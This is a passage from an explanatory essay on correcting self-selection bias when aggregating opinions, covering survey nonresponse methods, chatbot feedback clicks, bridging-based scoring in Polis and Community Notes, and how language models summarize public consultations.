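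*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) checks such corrections against the truth. It uses a survey about the labor market during the COVID-19 pandemic that offered people randomly assigned payments to take part, and links it to administrative records that also cover the people who refused. Participants and nonparticipants differed a lot, even after adjustment for observable traits. The paper's selection model lets people differ in two hidden ways in how they decide to participate, and Dutz and colleagues report that its estimates were closer to the truth than those of the other methods they tried. Their results support randomized incentives, but an aggregator that only collects existing reviews cannot randomize incentives.

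Random assignment can also reveal that the bias differs between groups. In *Nonignorable Nonresponse in Political Surveys*, Bailey (2024) used randomized treatments that affected response in a 2019 US survey. The results suggest that nonresponse understated Donald Trump's popularity among Democrats and overstated it among Republicans. Applying one assumed ratio to all voters would have made the estimate worse for one of the parties.

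Some versions of the model don't use Z. In *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026) ordered respondents to the 2024 American National Election Study by how much they had liked the interview. They treated those who disliked it as the most similar to people who refused to take part, and extended the pattern in respondents' answers to the refusers. With an assumed nonresponse rate of 65%, the correction raised the estimated share of people who were not at all satisfied with their lives from 2% to 15%, but hardly changed the estimates of opinion on the death penalty.

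The jump in dissatisfaction is only as reliable as the ordering. Unhappy people may give low ratings to everything, including interviews, without being any less likely to take part, in which case the correction would be too large. Lafférs and colleagues present the result as an illustration of how sensitive the answer is, and call for further work.

### Asking some of the people who stayed silent

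A hotel with a guest list can find out what silent guests think by drawing some of them at random and pressing them for an answer. Suppose it phones 100 of the 962, all of them reply, and 71 were satisfied. The estimate for all guests is

(14 + 962 × 0.71) / 1,000 ≈ 70%

with a margin of error of about 9 points. This calculation needs no assumption about why people wrote reviews. It does assume that guests tell the caller what they really think.

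Some people will refuse again. If only 60 of the 100 reply and 43 of them were satisfied, the hotel can apply worst-case bounds to the other 40. Between 43% and 83% of the sample was satisfied, so the share among all guests is between 43% and 81%, before allowing for sampling error. That range is still wide, but without the 60 extra answers it was 1.4% to 97.6%. It narrowed because the hotel contacted few enough people to get answers from most of them.

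Many surveys already send reminders to everyone who hasn't replied. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) uses the differences between early and late respondents to estimate the opinions of people who never reply. This requires no special sample, but it assumes that the trend continues among people who ignore every reminder. The Airbnb guests who ignored the coupon, for example, might have been less happy than those it persuaded, or content but busy.

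### Using records of people who left no rating

Companies often have records of customers who never rated them, such as chats with support staff. Chen and colleagues use language models to turn these records into evidence about the missing ratings. Their method doesn't require the models to predict the ratings accurately.

Suppose a language model reads the front-desk log for all 100,000 guests of the hotel chain and flags stays with an unresolved problem. It flags 10% of the guests who wrote positive reviews, 60% of those who wrote negative ones and 25% of all guests. If the flags are equally common among silent guests with the same opinions, the share of satisfied guests, s, must satisfy

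0.10 × s + 0.60 × (1 − s) = 0.25

which gives s = 0.70. The flags are a poor guide to any individual guest, since 40% of the dissatisfied ones have no flag, but they are enough to recover the overall figure. With five possible ratings and only a yes-or-no flag, the same reasoning usually gives a range.

The method assumes that among guests with the same opinion, those with a flag are no more likely to write a review than those without one. But a guest who argued with the front desk may be angrier than one who was quietly disappointed, and so more likely to write. If 80% of negative reviewers had flags but only 60% of all dissatisfied guests did, the estimate would rise to 79%. Chen and colleagues show how to widen the range when the assumption is only roughly true.

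A test of the method used 3,300 customer-service chats from JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, which human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Language models playing different people decided whether to leave a rating, and language models also read the chats. The readings narrowed the range for the average rating from 2.05 points to 0.23, and the middle of the narrower range was off by 0.06 points on average. Factual yes-or-no questions, such as whether the problem had been resolved, narrowed the range most. Asking a model to imitate a particular customer worked less well. It also made the assumption more likely to fail, because a customer's personality can affect whether they leave a rating.

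Real customers may be harder to study than simulated ones. The original range of 2.05 points implies that about half of the simulated customers left a rating, and far fewer real customers usually do. A language model also generated each simulated customer's choice of whether to respond, and a real angry customer's choice may depend on details of the chat in ways that a language model doesn't imitate.

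### Estimating a chatbot's quality from its clicks

Morandi and Viswanathan estimate a chatbot's quality by combining thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with outside knowledge of how users click. They tested this on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four chatbot answers to each prompt. An answer counted as good if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10. They used a program to group the prompts into 18 topics, then simulated which answers received a click.

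Each topic has three unknowns: the share of good answers, q, and the chances that a user clicks after a good answer, r₊, and after a bad one, r₋. The clicks provide only two statistics:

share of answers that get a click = q × r₊ + (1 − q) × r₋

share of clicks that are positive = q × r₊ / [q × r₊ + (1 − q) × r₋]

Two equations can't determine three unknowns. Adding another topic gives two more equations but also three more unknowns. The hotel also has three unknowns and only two statistics, 3.8% and 37%.

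In the main test, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones. The true share of good answers was 62.5%, and the methods gave these estimates:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share of positive clicks | 26% | – |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 38% | – |
| Model with equal click rates for good and bad answers within a topic | 36% | 33% to 40% |
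| Model with two click rates shared by all topics | 85% | 83% to 86% |
| Model with separate rates for each topic and only vague priors | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| Same model with informed priors | 55% | 38% to 72% |

A prior is a probability distribution describing what the analyst believes before seeing the data. The informed priors put r₊ at around 7%, most likely between 4% and 11%, and the ratio of r₋ to r₊ at around 2.5, most likely between 1.4 and 4.6. Only the model with these priors produced an interval that contained the true figure.

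Yet the models with the best and some of the worst estimates fitted the clicks about equally well. The model with informed priors was wrong by 8 points, and the one with equal click rates was wrong by 26. When the researchers tested how well each model predicted click counts for topics left out of the fitting, the model with informed priors was ahead by less than the uncertainty in the comparison. An aggregator that picked its correction by how well it fits the feedback could easily pick the wrong one.

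The informed priors succeeded in large part because of where they were centered. The simulation drew each topic's r₊ evenly from between 2% and 12%, so its average was 7%, the same as the center of the prior. Users clicked on 16.7% of the answers, and 26.2% of the clicks were positive, so 4.4% of all answers got a thumbs-up. Dividing this by 7% gives 62.4%, which is already close to the correct result. With a center of 10%, the same division would have given 44%. The prior for the ratio was less well placed, since its center of 2.5 would turn the raw 26% into only 47%. The model's estimate of 55% lies between that 47% and the 62.4%.

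A company with a real chatbot doesn't know the average of r₊. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest centering the prior for r₊ at twice the share of answers that get a thumbs-up, and the prior for the ratio at the number of thumbs-down per thumbs-up. These centers imply that half of the answers are good, however good the chatbot is. The priors are deliberately wide, but the clicks contain little information to correct the estimate.

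The researchers also varied how strong the bias could be. Their table of errors, in percentage points, shows that the correction can do harm:

| Highest possible ratio of r₋ to r₊ | Raw share | Inverse-probability weighting | Informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (satisfaction doesn't affect clicking) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

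When satisfaction had no effect on clicking, the model corrected for a bias that didn't exist, and its error was five times that of the raw share. So before an aggregator uses such priors, it needs evidence that dissatisfied users are more likely to click, and that evidence has to come from something other than the clicks.

In 50 repetitions of the main test, the 95% intervals of the model with informed priors always contained the true figure. This was easier to achieve because the intervals were typically 40 points wide and the prior for r₊ was centered correctly every time. The simulated users also agreed with GPT-4 about every answer they rated, whereas real users can misjudge an answer or click the wrong button. The grouping program discarded about half of the answers because their prompts didn't fit any topic. In a real product, the discarded prompts could be the unusual requests that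 a chatbot handles worst.

Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the model against a small set of conversations whose quality people have judged. If the company picks those conversations at random, the judgments also provide an estimate that needs no assumptions about clicking. In the main test, about 1,700 clicks and the informed priors produced an interval 34 points wide. Judgments of about 30 randomly chosen conversations would produce an equally narrow interval.

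## Scoring by agreement across groups

The corrections described so far try to estimate what the whole target population thinks, and most need information that a website may not have. An aggregator can instead look for statements that people on opposing sides accept. The results of this approach, called bridging-based scoring, depend much less on which side turns out in larger numbers.

Suppose 900 people from group A and 100 from group B vote on two statements. Statement X wins the approval of 90% of A but only 10% of B, while statement Y wins 70% of each group. Counting heads puts X first, by 82% to 70%. Multiplying the two groups' approval rates puts Y first:

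X: 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09

Y: 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49

Now 800 more members of B vote, and their opinions match those of the first 100. The products stay the same, but X drops from 82% to 50% by headcount and falls behind Y, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Post-stratification would also remove the effect of turnout, but only if the aggregator knows each group's share of the population. The product can be calculated without those shares because it measures how acceptable a statement is to both sides, not how much of the population approves of it. If A makes up 90% of the population and the voters are typical of their groups, then 82% of the population approves of X and the headcount is right. The product also gives a small group a great deal of influence. If ten more of B's 100 voters approved of X, X's score would double to 0.18, while ten more approvals from A would raise it by about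 1%.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, a 2026 comparison of selection methods, instead measures consensus by the approval rate in the least satisfied group, which gives X 0.10 and Y 0.70. The two rules sometimes rank statements differently. If all of A and 40% of B accept one statement, and 60% of each group accept another, multiplying the groups' rates ranks the first higher (0.40 to 0.36), but using only the lowest rate ranks the second higher (0.60 to 0.40).

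### How Polis finds groups and consensus

Polis is an online consultation tool whose participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. It doesn't ask which side they are on. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software infers groups from the votes:

1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Participants who have voted on very few statements, typically fewer than seven, are left out.
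2. It reduces each row to a point on a two-dimensional map, using principal component analysis, so that people who vote alike are close together.
3. It sorts the points into up to 100 small clusters with K-means, a method that keeps the members of each cluster close to the cluster's center. It then sorts those clusters into between two and five groups.
4. It picks the number of groups with the best silhouette coefficient, which compares how close points are to their own group with how close they are to the nearest other group.
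5. It estimates how likely each group is to agree with each statement, and multiplies these estimates across the groups.

The result of the last step is the statement's group-informed consensus. For each group, the estimate is

(1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted)

The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from counting too much. If only two members of a group have voted and both agreed, the estimate is 75%, not 100%. These additions also make the product change slightly with turnout, though hardly at all in groups of 100 or more.

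Polis also lists representative statements for each group. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that these depend on how much more likely the group's members are than everyone else to vote a certain way. Members of A are more than eight times as likely as members of B to agree with X, so X would represent A well even though it scores badly on consensus.

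The groups can be small. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a consultation on AI regulation by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic project, in which 104 people voted online and Polis reported five groups. That is an average of about 21 people per group, and in a group of that size one vote could move the approval rate by almost 5 percentage points.

A large turnout can also affect the result by changing the groups. Suppose 80% of A and 60% of B approve of a third statement. It scores 0.48, just behind Y's 0.49. If more of A's members vote and Polis splits A into two groups with the same approval rates, A's opinion counts twice. The third statement then scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.38, ahead of Y's 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34.

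### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes lets volunteers on the social network X write notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them. Other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X displays only the notes that score well enough.

The program started with a majority rule. According to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, a note needed "helpful" ratings from at least 84% of its raters. If 900 members of A and 100 of B had rated a note, it could have passed with the support of 95% of A and 10% of B. X replaced this rule on February 28, 2022, with a model that predicts each rating as

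predicted rating = μ + l_r + h_n + v_r × v_n

Ratings count as 1, 0.5 or 0. μ reflects how favorable ratings are overall, and l_r is the leniency of rater r. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are v_r and v_n, and their product is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The note's score is h_n, the approval that the other terms don't explain.

To see how this works, treat X and Y as notes. Let μ be 0.2, let A's members have a viewpoint of 1 and B's a viewpoint of −1, and assume that nobody is especially lenient or strict. For note X, the model has to match average ratings of 0.9 from A and 0.1 from B:

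0.2 + h + v = 0.9

0.2 + h − v = 0.1

This gives h = 0.3 and v = 0.4, so the model attributes much of X's support to viewpoint. For note Y, h is 0.5 and v is 0. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic rule, which is to display a note if h_n is above 0.4 and v_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. Only Y meets both conditions.

The model learns all these terms, including the viewpoints, from the ratings alone, by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large terms. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalty as 0.15 times the squares of μ, l_r and h_n, but only 0.03 times the squares of the viewpoint terms. The model therefore tends to attribute a rating to viewpoint when either viewpoint or helpfulness could explain it.

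These penalties let turnout back in. If they apply to every rating, and μ and the raters' viewpoints stay as above, the notes' scores are:

| | 900 raters from A, 100 from B | 500 raters from each |
|---|---|---|
| Note X | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Note Y | 0.36 | 0.43 |

When most raters come from A, Y misses the threshold of 0.4, even though 70% of each group found it helpful. Because most of its support comes from A, it looks more partisan than it is. A's high turnout can therefore keep Y hidden, although it doesn't get X displayed.

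A note also needs at least five ratings, and a person's ratings count only after they have rated at least ten notes. X's documentation from March 2025 describes a delay of at least 30 minutes before a note appears. If a second model predicts that the note will soon lose its status, the delay can last up to 180 minutes longer.

### Few notes reach readers

Chuai and colleagues examined 437,396 notes from November 2022 to June 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, but 30.2% of those later disappeared because new ratings lowered their scores, so about 7% of all the notes stayed up. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, counted only notes that called a post misleading. By March 2025, X had displayed 12.0% of these. Another 2.8% had been judged "not helpful", and 85.2% had no verdict. Meta, which has adopted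 a similar system, had published 6% of more than 15,000 notes by September 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*.

A low display rate isn't necessarily a fault, since many notes may deserve to stay hidden. The rate also doesn't separate poor notes from notes that too few people have rated, as R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* points out. More recent checks start from posts known to be false. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that the program missed 93.1% of the false claims in its study of the US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (October 2026). On Instagram, notes covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*.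 The scoring rule isn't responsible for all of these gaps, since posts can also go without a note when nobody writes one.

Truong and colleagues tested the scoring rule on its own by running X's published code on simulated ratings of notes whose true helpfulness they had set. When all 2,000 simulated raters rated every note, the algorithm hid only 1.3% of the notes it should have displayed. When the raters rated only some notes, in a pattern copied from X, it hid more than 40% in every scenario. The scenarios also differed in other ways, but missing ratings probably explain much of the increase. Mistakes became more common when raters tended to rate notes from their own side, and less common when they tended to rate notes from the other side.

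*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes a way to reach a verdict on a note with fewer ratings. X's model removes the effect of viewpoint, then gives all raters equal influence on a note's score. The proposed model gives more influence to raters whose judgments, after the effect of viewpoint is removed, track the notes' estimated quality. In tests on widely rated notes from before the 2024 US election, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to be as accurate as X's model. The tests measured accuracy as agreement with the score a note would get from many more ratings, because the notes' true quality is unknown.

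It is less clear whether bridging selects better notes than majority rule did. Bertani and colleagues asked ten people to judge each of 160 notes, half from before the 2022 change to bridging and half from after. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 to 15.5, but the difference could be due to chance. Fewer notes received a verdict under bridging. Raters became less divided into two camps after the change, but the number of contributors was also growing, which may have reduced the division too.

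### When one side is absent

If nobody from B votes, B's opinion can't affect the score. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, explains that Polis never considers fewer than two groups. Polis would therefore divide A's members by some smaller disagreement and still report agreement across groups. If 90% of each new group approved of X, which B rejects, X would score 0.81, beat Y's 0.49, and appear to be the consensus.

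There is some evidence that both sides take part in Community Notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated the political positions of people who post on X in 13 countries from the politicians they follow, and compared these positions with the viewpoints that the model assigns to notes. Given two notes from opposite sides of the model's scale, the positions of the people whose posts received the notes can be used to tell which note is on which side about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The scale therefore roughly matches each country's main political divide. But one scale can't capture every disagreement, and people without a strong presence on either side may still be missing.

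Scoring also can't make up for notes that nobody writes. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the program across languages, states that bridging algorithms do not address bias due to omission.

### Self-selection within each group

Members of each group still choose whether to vote. Suppose members of B who like statement Y are four times as likely to vote as those who don't. If 70% of B's voters approve of Y, only 37% of B as a whole does. Y's true product is then 0.70 × 0.37 = 0.26 instead of 0.49. That is still higher than X's 0.09, but most of B doesn't approve of Y. This could happen if B's more moderate members feel more comfortable on a website where A is in the majority.

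In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found that about 20% of raters had given 80% of some 184 million ratings. Among people who rated notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans, the most active were also the most partisan. When the researchers removed the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters and ran X's algorithm again, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) were no longer displayed.

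Some people rate notes because others have asked them to. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel whose more than 160,000 subscribers were asked to vote down a note correcting one of the channel's claims. The note was already being displayed, and it lost that status after about a day. The article doesn't establish that the subscribers caused this, but Chuai and colleagues found a similar pattern across many notes. Ratings surge once a note appears. People who usually agree with its author add more support, while those who usually disagree vote it down, and their votes contribute substantially to notes disappearing.

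The model treats new raters as neutral until it has enough of their ratings to estimate a viewpoint, so a partisan newcomer can pass for an impartial judge, although the ten-rating minimum gives some protection. X's waiting period gives more raters time to respond, and the model that can extend it also checks for sudden bursts of ratings. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025) mentions a more thorough remedy, letting juries of randomly chosen users select the notes. A campaign couldn't choose who is asked to serve, though the people asked could still decline.

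### True statements that divide people

A note can be accurate and still fail because one side dislikes it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about elections with all notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

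By comparison, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation were displayed. Election notes might also be less accurate, so these figures alone don't show that the algorithm hid good ones. But ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished.

Defenders of bridging can reply that it was meant to find notes that people on both sides will trust, not to measure truth. The notes that X displays mostly agree with professional fact-checkers. Notes that cite professional fact-checks are also displayed more often than average, at a rate of 21.3% in the United States. This is a good defense of the notes that appear, but it doesn't help readers of a false post whose correction isn't displayed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore see professional fact-checking as a complement to Community Notes. X could also lower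 its threshold, but it would then display more notes that only one side accepts.

For opinions, an aggregator can avoid much of this problem by also publishing the disagreements. Polis does this by listing each group's representative statements next to the consensus. A summary that a person or a language model wrote from the consensus list alone would leave out statement X, which 82% of the voters supported.

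## How language models turn many opinions into one summary

Anyone who reads all 38 of the imaginary hotel's reviews can see that 14 are positive and 24 are negative, but someone who reads only a language model's summary has to trust that it reflects them. To produce that summary, an aggregator chooses which reviews to give the model, finds the themes in them, matches each review to the themes, counts the matches and writes the text. Some systems leave all of this to a single prompt, but each step still has to be settled somehow. Opinions can drop out at every step, so the summary may include only some of the views of a group that was already self-selected.

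The second selection can make the first one worse. Satisfied guests are a majority of the hotel's guests but a minority of its reviewers. Suppose the model favors the more common opinion and is half as likely to reflect a positive review as a negative one. The 14 positive reviews then count for only 7, against 24 negative ones, and the paragraph is 23% positive. In Bethlehem's formula, each person's weight was proportional to ρ_k, their chance of answering. In a summary it is proportional to

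ρ_k × s_k

where s_k is the chance that the text reflects the person's opinion once they have submitted it. A dissatisfied guest had four times the weight of a satisfied one among the reviews, and has eight times the weight in the summary.

### Choosing which opinions the model reads

Long inputs are expensive and can make summaries worse, so an aggregator may give the model only some of the opinions. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026) tested ways to pick 20 opinions that resemble the full set. Their software labels every opinion by sentiment, emotion and topic. It then looks for 20 opinions with about the same mix of labels as the full set, favoring those that use many of the most common topic words.

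They tried this on Amazon reviews, TripAdvisor reviews and posts about the 2024 US election, and compared the topics in each sample with those in the full set. Their measure was the F1 score, which also appears in most tests of consultation tools. It combines recall, the share of the correct items that a system finds, with precision, the share of its findings that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

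The balanced samples scored 0.65 to 0.68, and random samples of 20 scored 0.57. GPT-5's summaries of the balanced samples were also closer in meaning to its summaries of the full sets. The samples contained about 97.5% less text than the full sets.

The labels used to balance a sample matter as much as the balancing method. When Marozzo and Iannicelli balanced the sample by sentiment alone, it covered topics no better than a random one. Rare topics can also disappear. The fastest of their three methods gives each topic a quota of 20 times its share of the opinions, rounded to a whole number. If 9 of a hotel's 400 reviews are mainly about bedbugs, the quota is 0.45, which rounds to zero, whereas a random sample of 20 would include at least one of those reviews 37% of the time. Such losses might not show up in the topic scores, because a language model listed the topics in the full set and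 may have also missed bedbugs.

A balanced sample in this sense has the same mix as the respondents. For the imaginary hotel, it would contain 7 positive reviews and 13 negative ones. But an aggregator could use the same step to correct for self-selection. In the survey about closing a street to cars, where 90% of the respondents but only half of the city's adults were under 35, the aggregator could give the model ten comments from each age group. This would apply post-stratification to text, and it would have the same weakness, because the ten older people would still have chosen to comment themselves.

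### Finding the themes

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Civil servants traditionally read some of the responses, list the themes and then go through the rest, noting which themes each one mentions. Two government tools now do much of this work. The government's Incubator for AI built one, called Consult. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of it on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes the other, which the department developed with the Alan Turing Institute and has used on 200,000 responses.

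Both tools draw their themes from all the responses, while human analysts often rely on 100 to 200 of them. The Consult tool groups similar responses to produce a long list of themes, then condenses it. The transport tool uses several language models to propose common themes as well as rare ones, called "golden insights". Staff then edit each tool's list.

The Department for Transport tested its tool's unedited lists of themes on 11 questions for which human analysts had already made their own lists. The tool found about 75% of the analysts' themes. On 32 questions from live consultations, its first lists included 90% of the themes that staff eventually approved. The 90% figure is probably too high, because the staff started from the tool's lists and may not have thought of themes that were missing from them.

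To catch missing themes, the department's staff read a random sample of responses. If a share p of the responses mention a theme, the chance that n randomly chosen responses all lack it is

(1 − p)^n

A random sample of 150 responses has a 5% chance of missing a theme that appears in 2% of all responses. But if only 10 people out of 10,000 raise a point, such as a danger to wheelchair users at one junction, a sample that size will miss it 86% of the time. Reading a sample is therefore a good way to check only for common themes.

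If a theme is missing from the list, the tool can't count the responses that mention it. The Department for Transport cites a test by Francis and colleagues (2024) in which language models both came up with the themes and matched responses to them. The best model had an F1 score of only 0.45 when compared with people who had done both steps.

Something similar happened in the Scottish consultation. The label "Other" was for responses that gave a reason not on the list. Reviewers used it 793 times, and Consult used it 47 times. Some of these labels were mistakes, and reviewers gave others to responses that were simply negative. However, the reviewers later concluded that Consult's original long list had included most of the missing themes, which disappeared when the list was shortened. An aggregator could keep the long list and show readers only its most common entries, so that rare themes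 would at least remain in the data.

### Matching opinions to themes

Once the list is final, a language model reads each response and marks the themes it mentions. Suppose a reviewer thinks a response mentions themes A and C, but the tool marks only A. The tool's precision is 1 because everything it marked is correct, and its recall is 0.5 because it found only half of the themes. The F1 score is 0.67.

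Makinson and colleagues calculated the F1 score for each response in the Scottish consultation, and the average was 0.76. Reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same themes for 62% of responses. The Department for Transport also mentions a test on a call for evidence by the Independent Water Commission, in which Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against human reviewers, higher than the reviewers scored against each other.

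The errors in the Scottish test were not random, though. Reviewers added a theme 1,671 times and removed one 763 times, so Consult's counts were too low overall. A few themes caused many of the changes. These are the counts for the three most common themes in one question:

| | Theme A | Theme B | Theme C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | 318 | 277 | 109 |
| After human review | 250 | 329 | 142 |

Makinson and colleagues argue that policymakers care more about the ranking of themes than about exact counts, and that the rankings were nearly identical. Themes moved by only about one place on average, but in this question the top two swapped places, so a summary that began with "the most common concern" would have named the wrong one. In two of the other five questions, one theme moved five places.

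The transport tool asks several language models about each response and assigns a theme only if most of them agree. Its F1 score was 0.75 on questions that human analysts had coded independently. It scored 0.93 on seven questions in live consultations, but those reviewers saw the tool's answers and changed the ones they disagreed with. A reviewer in a hurry may accept a doubtful answer they wouldn't have given themselves. The Scottish test had the same weakness, since its reviewers also started from the tool's answers and typically spent 23 seconds on each response.

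The Department for Transport also reports that the tool and human coders agreed on more than 92% of their decisions. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because most decisions are easy. If a response mentions two of 20 themes, a tool that never assigned any theme would still agree with a human coder on 18 of the 20 decisions, or 90%. The department therefore reports Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance. By that measure, it found that the tool generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another.

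A tool could also be less accurate on some people's responses, such as those written in slang or with many mistakes. That would reduce those people's influence even though they made the effort to respond. The department compared the tool's accuracy across demographic groups and found no systematic differences.

### Two standards for a fair summary

The last step is to write the text, and even an accurate count of opinions doesn't determine how much space each should get. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) describes two standards for this. Equal representation gives every group the same amount of text, and proportional representation gives each group the same share of the summary as it has of the input. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a third, equal coverage, under which a summary should be equally likely to cover an opinion whichever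 group it comes from.

Proportional and equal coverage can require very different summaries. Suppose twelve guests review a hotel. Eight praise the location, and four of those also praise the staff. The other four guests each have a different complaint: noise, breakfast, wifi and a slow elevator. A proportional summary could include the praise for the location and staff and the complaint about the elevator, matching the two-to-one ratio of positive to negative reviews. An equal summary could include the praise for the location and all four complaints, which covers one point from each guest.

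| | Location, staff, elevator | Location and all four complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Positive share of the summary's statements | 67% | 20% |
| Average coverage of a positive review | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Average coverage of a negative review | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Coverage here is the chance that a randomly chosen statement in the summary matches something in a randomly chosen review. The three statements in the shorter summary match 8, 4 and 0 of the eight positive reviews, so its coverage of them is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.50. They match 0, 0 and 1 of the four negative reviews, so its coverage of those is 0.25 / 3 = 0.08. This summary is exactly proportional, because two-thirds of its statements and two-thirds of the reviews are positive, but it omits the complaints of three of the four dissatisfied guests. The longer summary covers both groups equally, but a reader who counts its statements might think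 that most guests were unhappy.

Li and colleagues argue that counting statements makes little sense when many reviews repeat the same point. One sentence can cover all eight positive reviews, and a language model can add words such as "most" or "a few" to show how many people share the view. The longer summary could begin with "most reviewers praised the location" and attribute each complaint to one guest, so readers would see both the range of opinions and how common each one is.

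Self-selection also affects the two standards differently. If eight more satisfied guests posted reviews like the first eight, 80% of the reviews would be positive, and a proportional summary would need more praise. The longer summary would still have equal coverage, because the average for positive reviews would remain 0.20. Like bridging, equal coverage doesn't depend on how many people from each side take part, as long as they make the same points. The accuracy of a word like "most" does depend on those numbers, so a summary that uses such words needs to make clear that they refer to reviewers.

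To score a summary automatically, Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 split it into statements with one fact each, and a second model estimated whether each document supported each statement. With K groups, their measure of unfairness is

(1/K) × Σ |p − p_k|

where p is the average coverage of all documents and p_k is the average coverage of those in group k. It is 0 for the longer hotel summary and 0.21 for the shorter one. They applied it to 13 language models from 2024 or earlier, which summarized product reviews, tweets and news articles. In each domain, most of the models tended to overrepresent certain groups.

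On all five datasets, summaries made of randomly chosen sentences scored as well as or better than every language model's summaries on this measure, where a lower score means smaller differences in coverage between groups. But a random sentence is often so specific that only one document supports it, so coverage is low for every group and the differences are small. A low score can therefore mean that a summary represents everyone equally badly, so this result isn't a good reason to use random sentences.

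### Minority opinions get less representation

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, built a larger test called DeliberationBank. They asked ten questions about subjects such as tipping, health care and tariffs, and collected 300 opinions on each from people recruited to resemble the US population. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each gave their own opinion on a question and judged a summary of the opinions on that question. Among other things, they rated how well the summary reflected their perspective, on a scale from 1 to 5.

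Asking people to judge every summary would be slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model instead. Zhu and colleagues had language models rate the same summaries that people had rated. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's did not exceed 0.4 for any of the four qualities rated. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, DeliberationJudge, on 80% of the human judgments and tested it on the rest. Its average correlation with people was 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. No judge could reach 1, because two people can disagree about the same summary, but a correlation of 0.20 is too weak to show which of two similar summaries people would prefer.

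The researchers used DeliberationJudge to score 18 language models. Average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 mini scored highest. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, then leveled off at about 100 opinions.

To test how well summaries represent minority opinions, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries were less representative of people who said theirs differed than of the others. On tariffs, the gap in representativeness was as large as 0.08, or about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale that people used. That is more than the difference in average score between the best and the worst of the 18 models. On how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02.

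The researchers then extended the analysis to all ten questions, using software to identify opinions unlike most of the others. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 between randomly chosen groups. It was similar for every model, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040.

These gaps arose after people had given their opinions, so they come on top of any self-selection. The measured gaps are only as reliable as DeliberationJudge, which produced all the scores. It might underrate how well a summary reflects an unusual opinion because its training data contained few such opinions. The comparison with random groups rules out chance, but it can't detect this kind of scoring error.

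The paper's abstract also names the order of the opinions as a source of bias, but its test doesn't support this. Zhu and colleagues gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions and found no consistent pattern in whether the summaries better represented opinions near the beginning or the end. Shuffling the same opinions and comparing the resulting summaries would be a more direct test, since order could affect which points a model includes without always favoring one end of the list.

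### Having the model count before it writes

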